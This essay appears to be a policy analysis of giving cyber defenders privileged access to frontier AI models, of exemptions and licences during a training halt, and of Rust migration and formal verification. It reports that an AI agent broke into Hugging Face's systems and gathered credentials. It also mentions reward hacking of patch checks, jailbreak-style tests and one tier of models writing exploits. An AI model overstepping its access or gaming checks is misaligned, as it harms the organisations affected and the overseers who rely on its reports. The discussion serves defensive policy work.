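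The idea of giving defenders first access predates Mythos. Ee and Kraprayoon write in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that they coined the term "differential access" in a 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The aim is to widen the gap between what defenders and attackers can do, which requires more than denying attackers access. One of the report's proposals was to form small coalitions in which AI developers would help organisations central to the software supply chain find and fix flaws. Its examples of such organisations included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which later joined Project Glasswing.

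### Who gets in, and what they may do

Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners by how much damage an attack on their software could do. In June 2026, it estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The roughly 50 partners it started with in April were mainly large American companies. The roughly 150 it added in June came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

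OpenAI admitted more people sooner. It began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and expanded it to thousands of people in April. A broader programme called Daybreak followed in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak by 3 September.

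Both companies now sort defenders into levels. OpenAI introduced its current two levels in August, and Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program from one to three on 6 October.

| Level | Who can apply | What it is for | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit on users; decision normally within two days |
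| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, building exploits | Up to 75 users; decision meant to take two weeks, but often slower |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users; the US government helps review applications |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, reviewing code, checking patches | General models with the outer filters removed |
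| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Advanced research on flaws, testing exploits | Models trained specially for security work |

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual must show government photo ID to qualify. A company that tests other people's security can qualify with an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and evidence of recent work. Even approved users may not use the models for extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data.

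OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with the React flaw that several groups attacked in December 2025. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit to demonstrate the flaw. With trusted access, it wrote one for a test server but would not try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, also prepared a tool for trying the exploit on a live website.

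### Records of use, and access to results only

Companies can catch misuse only if they can see what users do. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days, according to CyberScoop, and automated systems check it for harmful content. OpenAI warned in April that customers who want none of their data stored might face limits on its most permissive models.

Some defenders will dislike this because their requests may describe unfixed flaws. Anthropic exempts some organisations and plans to let others keep the records in cloud storage they control.

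Another approach is to give defenders a model's results without letting them operate it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through the Claude Security tool. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and a person has to approve each fix. Security companies can also build Mythos into products that don't let customers give it their own instructions.

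This should suit hospitals and small utilities, which rarely have anyone who could direct a hacking model. Some risk remains, because an attacker who got the tool to scan widely used open-source code would have a valuable list of its flaws.

### Governments as users

In September, OpenAI said it would approve every verified US government body, including state, local and tribal governments, for Daybreak Blue at half price. That covers CISA, which also helps coordinate a clearinghouse for AI-discovered flaws that the Treasury leads under a June executive order, according to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*.

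European governments have had more trouble getting access. Britain's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos in April, but the European Union had to negotiate for it. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Anthropic eventually offered the EU access and that OpenAI gave the European Commission its own cyber model. Most other governments had neither. The EU's cybersecurity agency lost Mythos when Anthropic withdrew it in June.

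The US government has also influenced who gets access. Just Security cites reports that the Trump administration opposed an earlier plan to add 70 organisations to Glasswing. A country that agreed to stop training its own models would give up its best chance of not depending on such decisions. Many governments would probably want guaranteed access to existing models before they joined a halt.

### Large firms, private gatekeepers and leaks

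The R Street Institute objects that tiered access favours large, well-known companies. It expects firms seeking approval to spend money on lawyers and lobbyists instead of security. It would rather give everyone the best models, since a bank can scan its own source code, which an attacker usually cannot do.

Starting with large suppliers makes sense because one fix to Windows or Firefox protects millions of people who never applied to any programme. The objection to this has also weakened since April. An open-source maintainer with an ordinary paid account can now apply to use Mythos. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, mainly for defenders with little money, and is training public bodies and water companies to use it.

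But a free account is not much use to a water company with nobody to run the model. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that a hospital needs people who can supervise a new tool and fit it in without disrupting patient care. They want governments to pay for tools made for such places and for engineers to work alongside the staff. R Street proposes opening the models to everyone, but that would not provide people to run them either.

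A different complaint is that private companies decide whom to protect. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that restricting Mythos may have been right for a time, but warns that less well-meaning companies could use the same controls to gain power. OpenAI agrees that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and says it relies on identity checks and objective criteria. But OpenAI still writes those criteria, and Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies.

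Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, want the US government to take the lead. That would make the choice of who gets access more accountable to Americans, but the June withdrawal showed that a government can cut off defenders worldwide in an afternoon. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help no matter who is in charge. They would matter more during a halt, because a defender turned down by one company could not wait for a rival to train an equally good model.

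Unauthorized people can also get access, as one group did when it reached Mythos through an Anthropic vendor. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid users to share access without permission. Since September, OpenAI has also required individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful.

The risk grows with the number of users. If each organisation has a 0.1 percent chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 18 percent with 200 organisations and about 86 percent with 2,000. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced tools, so the people running a programme of that size would have to assume that some attackers have access.

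A leaked account is a limited problem, because the company can close it and read the records of its use. Stolen model weights, the numbers that make up the model, are far worse, because the thief can run the model indefinitely without any filters. During a halt, stolen weights would stay valuable for longer, because no newer model would make them obsolete.

### How long the head start lasts

Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models trail the best restricted ones by about eight months, and Stimson cites a range of six to nine. Counting from April 2026, Stimson's range means open models would catch up with Mythos Preview between October 2026 and January 2027. R Street thinks the lead was already small, citing Aisle's tests, although those tests gave the cheap models a lot of help. Stimson concludes that money and political effort should go into patching and stronger systems instead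 of ever-tighter restrictions.

If every developer halted training, nobody would train the open model that would otherwise end defenders' head start. The halt would come too late to preserve much of Mythos Preview's lead, but it could preserve the lead of newer restricted models. If a trailing developer kept training and published its models, the head start would last only until it caught up.

The extra time could be valuable because maintainers fix reported flaws slowly. By 2 November they had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported. Even if they made all those patches after Glasswing began in April, they patched only about 90 a month, and at that rate the remaining 4,458 would take more than four years, although some are duplicates or flaws that maintainers will decide not to fix. An eight-month head start covers only a small part of that work, while a halt of several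 years could cover most of it if new reports did not arrive faster than maintainers could deal with them.

A longer head start also makes it harder to decide when to widen access. At present, competition largely determines the timing, because restricting a model achieves little once anyone can download its equal. During a halt, no equal would be released, so a company or government could keep the best models to a favoured group for years. The halt agreement could set a date for wider release, or tie it to progress, such as the share of serious reported flaws that users have patched.

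### Retraining safeguards during a halt

Companies limit what a model will do for hackers mainly by filtering requests and answers and by training the model to refuse. A company can switch off the filters for one customer without changing the model, but removing the refusals usually requires further training.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows that further training can increase a model's help with advanced hacking requests far more than removing its filters does. On a set of these requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with its filters on and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue, which removes them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained further, completed 95.0 percent. Most defensive work does not involve such requests, but if a halt banned all further training, defenders who needed help with them would have only the specialised models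 that companies had already made.

An exception for retraining a model's safeguards would be easy to abuse. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to refuse less and to get better at finding zero-days and building exploits. A regulator could allow retraining only if the model's hacking ability stayed the same. To check this, it would have to compare the retrained model with an earlier version that does not refuse, because a model that refuses most hacking tasks scores badly on them whatever its ability. OpenAI's first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber might have passed, since the company trained it mainly to be more permissive.

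Companies also retrain models to refuse to help attackers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers would keep looking for new tricks during a halt, and companies that could not retrain their models would have to rely on filters. Tighter filters tend to block more legitimate work, as Anthropic found after the Fable jailbreak. Most filters are themselves trained models, so a badly worded ban could stop companies from updating those too.

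OpenAI has already tried something like this combination on a small scale. After its models hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, it paused some frontier training for two weeks while it improved security and alignment training, and it held back one large run until 28 August. On 10 August, apparently while that run was still on hold, it opened Daybreak Blue and Red, which gave defenders access to existing models. The pause was far too short to show whether defenders could keep ahead of attackers this way.

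### Evidence that the programmes work

The number of approved organisations and the value of free credits measure how much help companies offer, but not whether it prevents attacks. A better measure would be the number of flaws that defenders fixed, and users patched, before a public model could find them. Researchers could estimate this by running each new public model on the old, unpatched code and recording when a model first finds each flaw. They would also need to run older public models with the same budget, to check whether defenders could have found the flaws without special access.

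Mozilla would probably do well on this test, because it took only weeks to fix the flaws that Mythos found, and most copies of Firefox update themselves. Most open-source projects seem likely to do much worse, since most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in November, when open models may already have been catching up. A full assessment would also have to count any attacks that people carried out through approved accounts, and only the AI companies can trace those.

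## Small security models and licences for defensive training

Wider access would let more defenders use the strongest existing models but would not improve those models. During a halt, improvement would have to come from training the rule still allowed. The rule might exempt small or narrow security models, and a regulator might license the training of some larger ones for defensive work.

### What a halt would cover

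A rule could define covered training by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B would fall far below the thresholds now under discussion, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Cisco made it by further training the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 on security documents. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens, so the original model took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations. Another 5 billion tokens of security text would add only about 2 × 10^20.

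In Cisco's tests, Foundation-Sec-8B matched GPT-4o mini and a Llama model almost nine times its size on some security tasks, though those tasks mostly tested knowledge. Zhuo and colleagues place such models at the first of three stages, in which a model can analyse a security issue. Exempting models like Cisco's from a halt would therefore carry little risk, but defenders would still lose most of what a halt would take from them.

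A compute threshold works much less well for powerful models. Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov commented there that the largest models, such as Mythos, could have used more, since Anthropic said only "most".

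IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, warned that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss some strong models. He said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. The Decoder explains that Anthropic's proposal would apply only to developers that are also above a certain commercial size. It would require audits and similar duties rather than a halt, but a halt could use the same threshold.

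Even the lower compute line would become outdated. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If so, a developer could now match Fable 5 with 10^26 operations, and three more improvements of that size would bring the figure below 4 × 10^24. Researchers could look for such improvements in small experiments that a compute line would allow, and attackers could use any results the researchers published.

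A threshold of 10^25 operations would also split the Llama 3.1 family. By the same estimate, training took about 6 × 10^24 operations for the 70-billion-parameter version and about 4 × 10^25 for the 405-billion-parameter version. If the rule counted the original training, law-abiding defenders could keep adapting only the smaller model, while attackers could adapt either in private because Meta has published both.

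Instead of compute, regulators could measure pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal but notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. A developer who wanted a better hacking model would probably do much of the work at that stage, so a limit on pretraining loss would barely constrain them. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, raised a similar concern about laws that assume progress comes from larger pretraining runs.

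A test of hacking ability would address the danger more directly. It would probably exempt Foundation-Sec-8B and cover GPT-5.6-Cyber, the security model OpenAI built on its general model GPT-5.6 Sol. *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (Montenegro, 2026) reports that OpenAI credits GPT-5.6-Cyber with finding more than 400 flaws that let an attacker gain extra privileges through an operating system's kernel. The model also found a flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

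But a regulator could easily misread the test. Montenegro treats the rise in completed requests, from 1.5 to 95 percent, as a gain in hacking success, although OpenAI had trained the newer model to refuse less. A regulator who made the same mistake might conclude that a little extra training had made the model more than 60 times better at hacking.

A third possibility is for the halt to cover only general models, but few useful security models are narrow enough to be exempt. Google's Sec-Gemini, an experimental model announced in April 2025, is a version of Gemini connected to databases of threats and known flaws. Google reported that Sec-Gemini beat other models by at least 11 percent on a test of threat intelligence, and attributed much of the lead to these connections. Google could update the databases during a halt without training anything, so defenders who use Sec-Gemini mainly to look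 up threats might lose very little.

The narrowest example comes from Team Atlanta, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the only finalist in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge that explored fine-tuned language models. Its model finds the parts of a program that another model needs to see before writing a patch. After the semifinal, Kim and colleagues studied a flaw in the web server nginx and found that including the definition of a data type was decisive in whether their system could write a valid patch. They then trained an agent to choose which missing code to fetch. An attacker could also use such an agent to study a program, but would still need another model to plan the attack.

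| Model | Base model and size | Line at 10^25 operations | Test of hacking ability | Rule for general models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Exempt | Probably exempt | Unclear, because it keeps some of Llama's general skills |
| Sec-Gemini | Gemini, size unpublished | May depend on whether Gemini's own training counts | Depends on the version of Gemini | Probably covered |
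| Team Atlanta's retrieval model | An existing model, fine-tuned | Probably exempt | Probably exempt | Probably exempt |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-5.6 Sol, size unpublished | May depend on whether Sol's own training counts | Covered | Probably covered |

### Training on top of an existing model

A regulator would have to decide whether to count the operations used to train the base model. If only new operations counted, a developer could split a large run into several small ones. Ten rounds of 9 × 10^24 operations would each stay under a threshold of 10^25 but total 9 × 10^25.

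If the halt covered every kind of further training, nobody could adapt a model that had already passed the limit on hacking ability, even to make it safer. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model, released on 5 November 2026, that the company trained both to find exploitable flaws and to stay within the limits researchers set for a test. A halt that broad would forbid the second kind of training as well as the first.

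One compromise would be to cap the total training compute that developers can add to a model during the halt. The cap might be 1 percent of the compute used to train the base model, with tests of hacking ability required before and after the added training. For a model that took 10^26 operations, the allowance would be 10^24, which is more than Meta used to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama from scratch. Even 1 percent could therefore teach a model a great deal, so safety would depend mostly on the tests.

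Distillation would need even less compute. Suppose a company collects 100,000 reports from a restricted model, each 10,000 tokens long, and uses them to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The training would take about 5 × 10^19 operations, or five millionths of the 10^25 line. The small model would probably not surpass the large one, so this would not advance the most capable models. But if the company published the small model, anyone could use some of the restricted skills. It would therefore make more sense to regulate who may hold a distilled model than how much compute is used to train it.

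An ability test would need a similar distinction. If developers could train any model that was no better at hacking than the best existing one, somebody could train and publish an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos. The limit for published models could instead be the level of the best open-weight models when the halt began. In July 2026, British and American government testers put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leaders on hacking tasks, according to Montenegro. Regulators would also need to test small models with good software around them, because Aisle's experiments suggest that such software can make a large difference.

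### What a licence would have to specify

A larger security model would need explicit permission. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order created a real licence requirement for AI models, but it covered access to finished models, not training. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the order's legal basis was uncertain. An earlier rule had extended controls to model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. The June order treated the model as controlled technology and its remote use as an export. The department had advised companies three times that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access. One customer with employees in Canada sued over the order.

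The law behind a training licence could avoid some of this trouble by setting separate rules for the weights, the model's outputs and access to the model. It would also have to specify who could work on the model. The department's later exemption for trusted partners had to cover their foreign employees as well as the organisations themselves.

The companies that already have strong models are the most capable candidates for a licence, but it would let them keep training while their rivals could not. They would have a strong incentive to describe ordinary improvements in coding as security work. To guard against this, a regulator could test a licensed model on unrelated tasks, such as AI research, and suspend the licence if those scores rose too much. Universities and open-source foundations would have less commercial reason to cheat, but they would have to rely on open-weight models unless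 a company lent them a stronger one.

The cyber ranges that Zhuo and colleagues propose would have strict network isolation, limits on the tools an agent can use and tamper-evident logs of every tool call. The Hugging Face break-in shows why a regulator should not take a company's word that its test environment is secure. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had moved through its internal systems over a weekend and collected credentials. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible until OpenAI identified one of its own unreleased models five days later. A licence could require an outside inspector to check the isolation and keep a copy of the logs.

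Such inspectors could resemble the "embedded evaluators" that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and instead proposes laws to control its pace. General models would still improve under such laws, though more slowly, so defenders would need an exemption less than they would under a halt.

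Restricting the training data would not make a model safe. Zhuo and colleagues argue that removing examples of exploits does not remove a model's ability to attack, because it can work out new attacks through general reasoning and coding. However, data rules could help keep unpatched flaws secret. Anthropic's reports of such flaws might make excellent training material, but anyone who stole a model trained on them might be able to recover some of the details. A licence could therefore limit the data to flaws that most users have already patched.

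Zhuo and colleagues propose testing successive versions of a model for attacking ability and using the results to decide where each version may run. A licence could add a rule for when training must stop. Suppose a model starts by correctly fixing 60 percent of the flaws in a test and exploiting 20 percent. If a later version fixes 75 percent and exploits 22 percent, it has improved mostly at repair, and training could continue. If it instead exploits 45 percent, the developer would have to return to the previous version. The testers would need versions of the model that do not refuse to attack.

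Each licensee could keep its own model weights, or all licensees could train and store their models in one secure data centre. A single site would be easier to inspect and guard, but a theft there could expose every licensed model. Defenders abroad might also hesitate to send their private code to a site that another government controls.

A company with a small security model could let users run it, send them its reports, or send them only patches. Patches reveal the least, but maintainers also want evidence that a flaw is real, so the company would probably have to include an input that triggers the flaw. It could still withhold any full exploit.

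### Training repair without training attack

All these terms would be much easier to enforce if developers could train a defensive model without also producing a better attacking one. This matters most when hacking ability triggered the halt, because a licence to train models that are better at finding bugs would allow what the halt was meant to stop.

The main objection is that training a model to find flaws also makes it useful to attackers. A script can easily check whether an exploit ran, as Montenegro points out, so a developer will naturally reward the model for proving that it can trigger a flaw.

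Defence has no test that is as easy to run. Showing that a system is secure might require considering every route an attacker could take, and a defence that nobody has broken may still fail against an attack nobody has tried. Montenegro, whose firm does business with many technology companies, therefore expects better models to widen the gap between attack and defence about as often as they narrow it. If that is right, defenders would lose less from a halt on general training than critics suppose, but an exemption for training bug-hunting models would be more dangerous.

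The objection is strong for finding flaws but weaker for fixing them. Montenegro accepts that defenders can check whether a patch has closed a particular hole. A developer can reward a model if, after its patch, the program still works and the input that triggered the flaw no longer does. The model doesn't have to produce that input, because large collections of past flaws include inputs that trigger them.

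DARPA separated finding flaws from repairing them in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues explain that teams in the semifinal could submit patches only for flaws they had triggered themselves, which disadvantaged systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs from every team. A licensed developer could train a repair model on inputs produced by other people or existing models.

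*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* describes a commercial example of training for repair alone.

In that 2025 paper, Meta's engineers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to turn reviewers' comments on code into corrections. They chose that size to balance accuracy, cost and speed. The comments were not specifically about security, so the example shows only that a company can train a model to correct code without rewarding it for attacks.

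However, the reward for patches has a serious weakness. Many of the patches that Zhang and colleagues studied passed every automatic check but were still wrong, and a model rewarded for passing such checks may learn to write more patches like them. Developers would need tougher checks, such as several inputs for each flaw, more fuzzing after the repair and regular human review. These would make training slower and more expensive, but they would address one of the main reasons maintainers cannot simply accept AI-written patches.

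It is less certain that attacking ability would stay the same. Carlini and colleagues found that the general improvements behind Mythos helped with both patching and exploiting. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that patching relies heavily on general coding skill. They ran two agents on the same Claude model and gave both the inputs that triggered the 63 planted flaws. The agent designed for security repairs correctly fixed 31 flaws, and Claude Code, a general coding tool, fixed 33. This evidence is indirect because the agents differed in their software, not their training. But a model that learned to understand programs better while writing patches could probably use some of that understanding in attacks.

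Detection is harder to separate from attack. Zhuo and colleagues cite VulnLLM-R, a specialised model that looks for flaws by reasoning about a program's state as it runs. It outperformed both static analysers and general reasoning models. A developer could train such a model on code that people have labelled as safe or flawed, without asking for an exploit. But many of those labels are wrong, often because the labellers lacked the surrounding code. Zhuo and colleagues list two detection tests on which the best scores are 12.9 and 77.8 percent, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of how a detector would perform elsewhere.

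A detector that provides no proof might also send maintainers more false alarms. An attacker could use an accurate one to find a flaw, then ask an existing model to build the exploit. Training detection separately therefore offers much less protection than training repair separately, unless the detector stays under the developer's control.

In that case, a service that returns only patches would stop most customers from using its model to plan an attack. It would not stop an employee or a thief with a copy of the weights, and attackers could still study the patches once maintainers published them. The service would also be too limited for defenders such as penetration testers, who need working exploits. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to provide exploits for this reason.

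Keeping the number of licensees small would reduce the risk of theft. Suppose each licensee holds its own weights and has an independent 1 percent chance each year of having them stolen. Over a three-year halt, the chance of at least one theft would be about 14 percent with five licensees and 78 percent with 50. But a small group would have less time for obscure software, and defenders would depend on which programs it chose to repair first.

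Secrecy could also make an international halt harder to maintain. Other countries would know that a few organisations were training models in secret to break into software, but could not easily tell whether this was for defence or espionage. They might demand their own inspectors, or issue similar licences to their own intelligence agencies. A licence limited to patch-writing would probably cause less suspicion, because inspectors could test saved versions of the model to check that it had not become much better at attacking.

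## Memory-safe languages and proof as substitutes for bug hunting

Even with a model that writes patches, defenders still repair flaws one at a time. They can also make whole classes of flaw impossible by using a safer programming language or by proving mathematically that the code behaves as it should. This could be especially valuable during a halt, because no later model can find a flaw that does not exist. But much of the recent progress has come from AI, so a halt might slow this work too.

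### How Rust prevents memory errors

Suppose a program in C sets aside eight bytes of memory for a user's name, and the next byte records whether the user is an administrator. If the programmer forgot to check the length of the name, an attacker can enter nine bytes, and the ninth will overwrite the administrator setting. C allows this because it does not check whether a program writes past the end of the memory it set aside.

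Rust does check, and it stops the program before the ninth byte does any damage. Its compiler also tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use memory after the program has given it up, another common mistake in C. A Rust program can still crash, so an attacker might be able to shut down a service, but that is usually much less serious than taking control of it.

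Java and Python also prevent most memory errors, but they are poor substitutes for C in an operating system, which needs precise control of the hardware. Rust allows that control, but programmers have to mark some code, such as code that communicates directly with hardware, as "unsafe", and the compiler cannot guarantee that this code uses memory correctly.

### Android's new code

Google adopted Rust, a memory-safe language, for new Android code and left most of the old C and C++ in place. Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they made up less than 20 percent of Android's flaws in 2025, down from more than 70 percent in 2019. The drop in the number is better evidence than the drop in the share, which could have happened just because Google was finding more flaws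 of other kinds.

Vander Stoep also compares how common memory-safety flaws are in each language. Google has found one in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. One flaw is a very small sample, but five more would raise the Rust figure only to 1.2. A bigger problem is that people have spent much longer searching the C and C++, so the Rust may contain flaws nobody has found yet. The true gap is probably smaller than these figures imply, though still very large.

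Google caught the one Rust flaw, in image-reading software, before release. Android's memory allocator, which puts guard areas around some blocks of memory, would also have kept attackers from exploiting it. Google still needs such protections because about 4 percent of its Rust is unsafe code and Android still contains a lot of C and C++.

Switching to Rust did not slow Google's programmers down. Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes only a quarter as often.

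Google could get these results without rewriting the old code because flaws in old code become rarer as people find and fix them. Ozment and Schechter found that flaws in OpenBSD had a half-life of roughly two and a half years. If Android's memory flaws had a half-life of two and a half years and Google had added no new ones, yearly reports would have fallen from 223 to about 56 in five years. The actual fall was slightly larger. The match may be partly luck, since Google was still adding a lot of C++ at the time.

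However, old code is safe only from the methods that people have already used to search it, as Mythos's discoveries in OpenBSD and FFmpeg showed. Code would probably become safer with age again if every developer observed the halt, but not if some kept training. Equipment that never gets updates becomes less safe with age, because its flaws remain while more of them become public.

CISA and the White House's cyber office have urged other software makers to adopt memory-safe languages too. The advice is part of a policy called "secure by design", under which makers should remove whole classes of flaw before they sell a product instead of leaving customers to install patches. CISA and the FBI also asked makers of products written in memory-unsafe languages to publish by the start of 2026 a plan for dealing with memory errors.

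That guidance is voluntary, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) explains this deadline to open-source projects. The act also requires secure design from December 2027, but it does not require any particular programming language.

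### Converting old code

In 2024, DARPA launched TRACTOR ("Translating All C to Rust"), partly because the US Defense Department has many long-lived systems that depend on C (DARPA, 2024). Dan Wallach, who manages the programme, told Hurley (2024) that organisations cannot afford to pay enough people to rewrite all their old code by hand.

In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) describe a tool they built at Intel to translate C programs. Conventional software divides a program into functions and data structures, and a language model translates them one at a time, starting with those that the others depend on. The tool rejects any translation that contains unsafe code or does not compile.

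They tried it on a version-control program of about 112,000 lines, using Claude Opus 4.6. The model translated about 4,600 pieces at roughly 55 cents each, or $2,500 in total. The result compiled and contained no unsafe code, but some commands crashed immediately. One function compared the memory locations of two pieces of data instead of their contents, and several others were empty placeholders. People working with a cheaper model fixed these problems in about eight hours, for another $6.50. The program then completed a benchmark without crashing, and one command gave the same results as the original.

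These checks covered only part of the program, and Arvinte and Cornelius had deliberately not used its test suite during translation. The tool did better on smaller programs with good tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 75 of 80 so that they passed every test, though none had more than 3,000 lines. Many real projects lack good tests, so Intel also had Mythos Preview write some. On average, these tests exercised 88 percent of a program's possible branches and cost $13 per project.

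*The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Washington think tank IFP, would convert 100 million lines of widely used open-source code to Rust before 2030 for $100 million. At the rates in Intel's experiment, a model could translate that much code for about $2.3 million, and the repairs would take about four person-years. The full cost would be much higher, because people would have to check every program in full and persuade its users to switch. IFP expects about 70 percent of the budget to go on expert staff. It also warns that many maintainers do not know Rust well enough to look after the converted code.

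Users would have to install a converted library just as they install a patch, so conversion does not end patch lag. But they would install it once, instead of a separate patch for every newly found memory flaw. Attackers would probably also learn less from it than from an ordinary patch, because a conversion changes every line.

### Proving that code meets its specification

Rust rules out memory errors, but formal verification can also rule out other mistakes. A person or a model first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do, and then a mathematical proof that the code meets it for every input the specification covers. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof.

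Formal verification used to take far too much work for most software. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, verifying the program Intel translated would take more than 250 person-years.

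Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects any invalid proof. A model that makes things up wastes computing time but does not mislead anyone about whether the proof is valid. This is a big advantage over AI-written bug reports and patches, which people still have to check.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported proofs for 123 open-source libraries, along with bugs that had gone undetected for years, in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). They started with the test programs, called harnesses, that fuzzers already use on these libraries. Claude proved that 239 of these harnesses would end normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, which covers more inputs than a fuzzer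 could ever try. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The proofs do not cover parts of a library that the tests never reach, and a program that ends normally can still give a wrong answer. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few phones or servers use. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that they do not cover hardware faults or libraries that a program loads while running. Some test programs needed repairs first, and Anthropic could not complete the proof for others. The proofs rule out many possible crashes in these libraries, but flaws can remain.

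Other companies have begun to verify software for more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most servers. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents proved several security properties of Signal's message encryption code, compiled for the processors in most phones. One of these properties is that somebody who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.

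The Signal project took four weeks and found no new flaws, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026). The system correctly identified known flaws when the researchers tried it on older versions. But the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library, as EconoTimes notes in *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

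### Proofs of the wrong thing

A proof checker cannot tell whether a specification describes what people want. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which researchers asked a model to write out a deliberately false claim, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The model added the assumption that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the claim applied to no cases, and a checker would accept a proof of it. Similarly, one could prove that a login page never admits an intruder by assuming that nobody ever logs in.

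If a model writes a mathematical description of some code, the proof applies only to that description, which may also differ from the code. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, cite a benchmark in which leading models wrote nearly perfect syntax but matched the real code only about 46 percent of the time.

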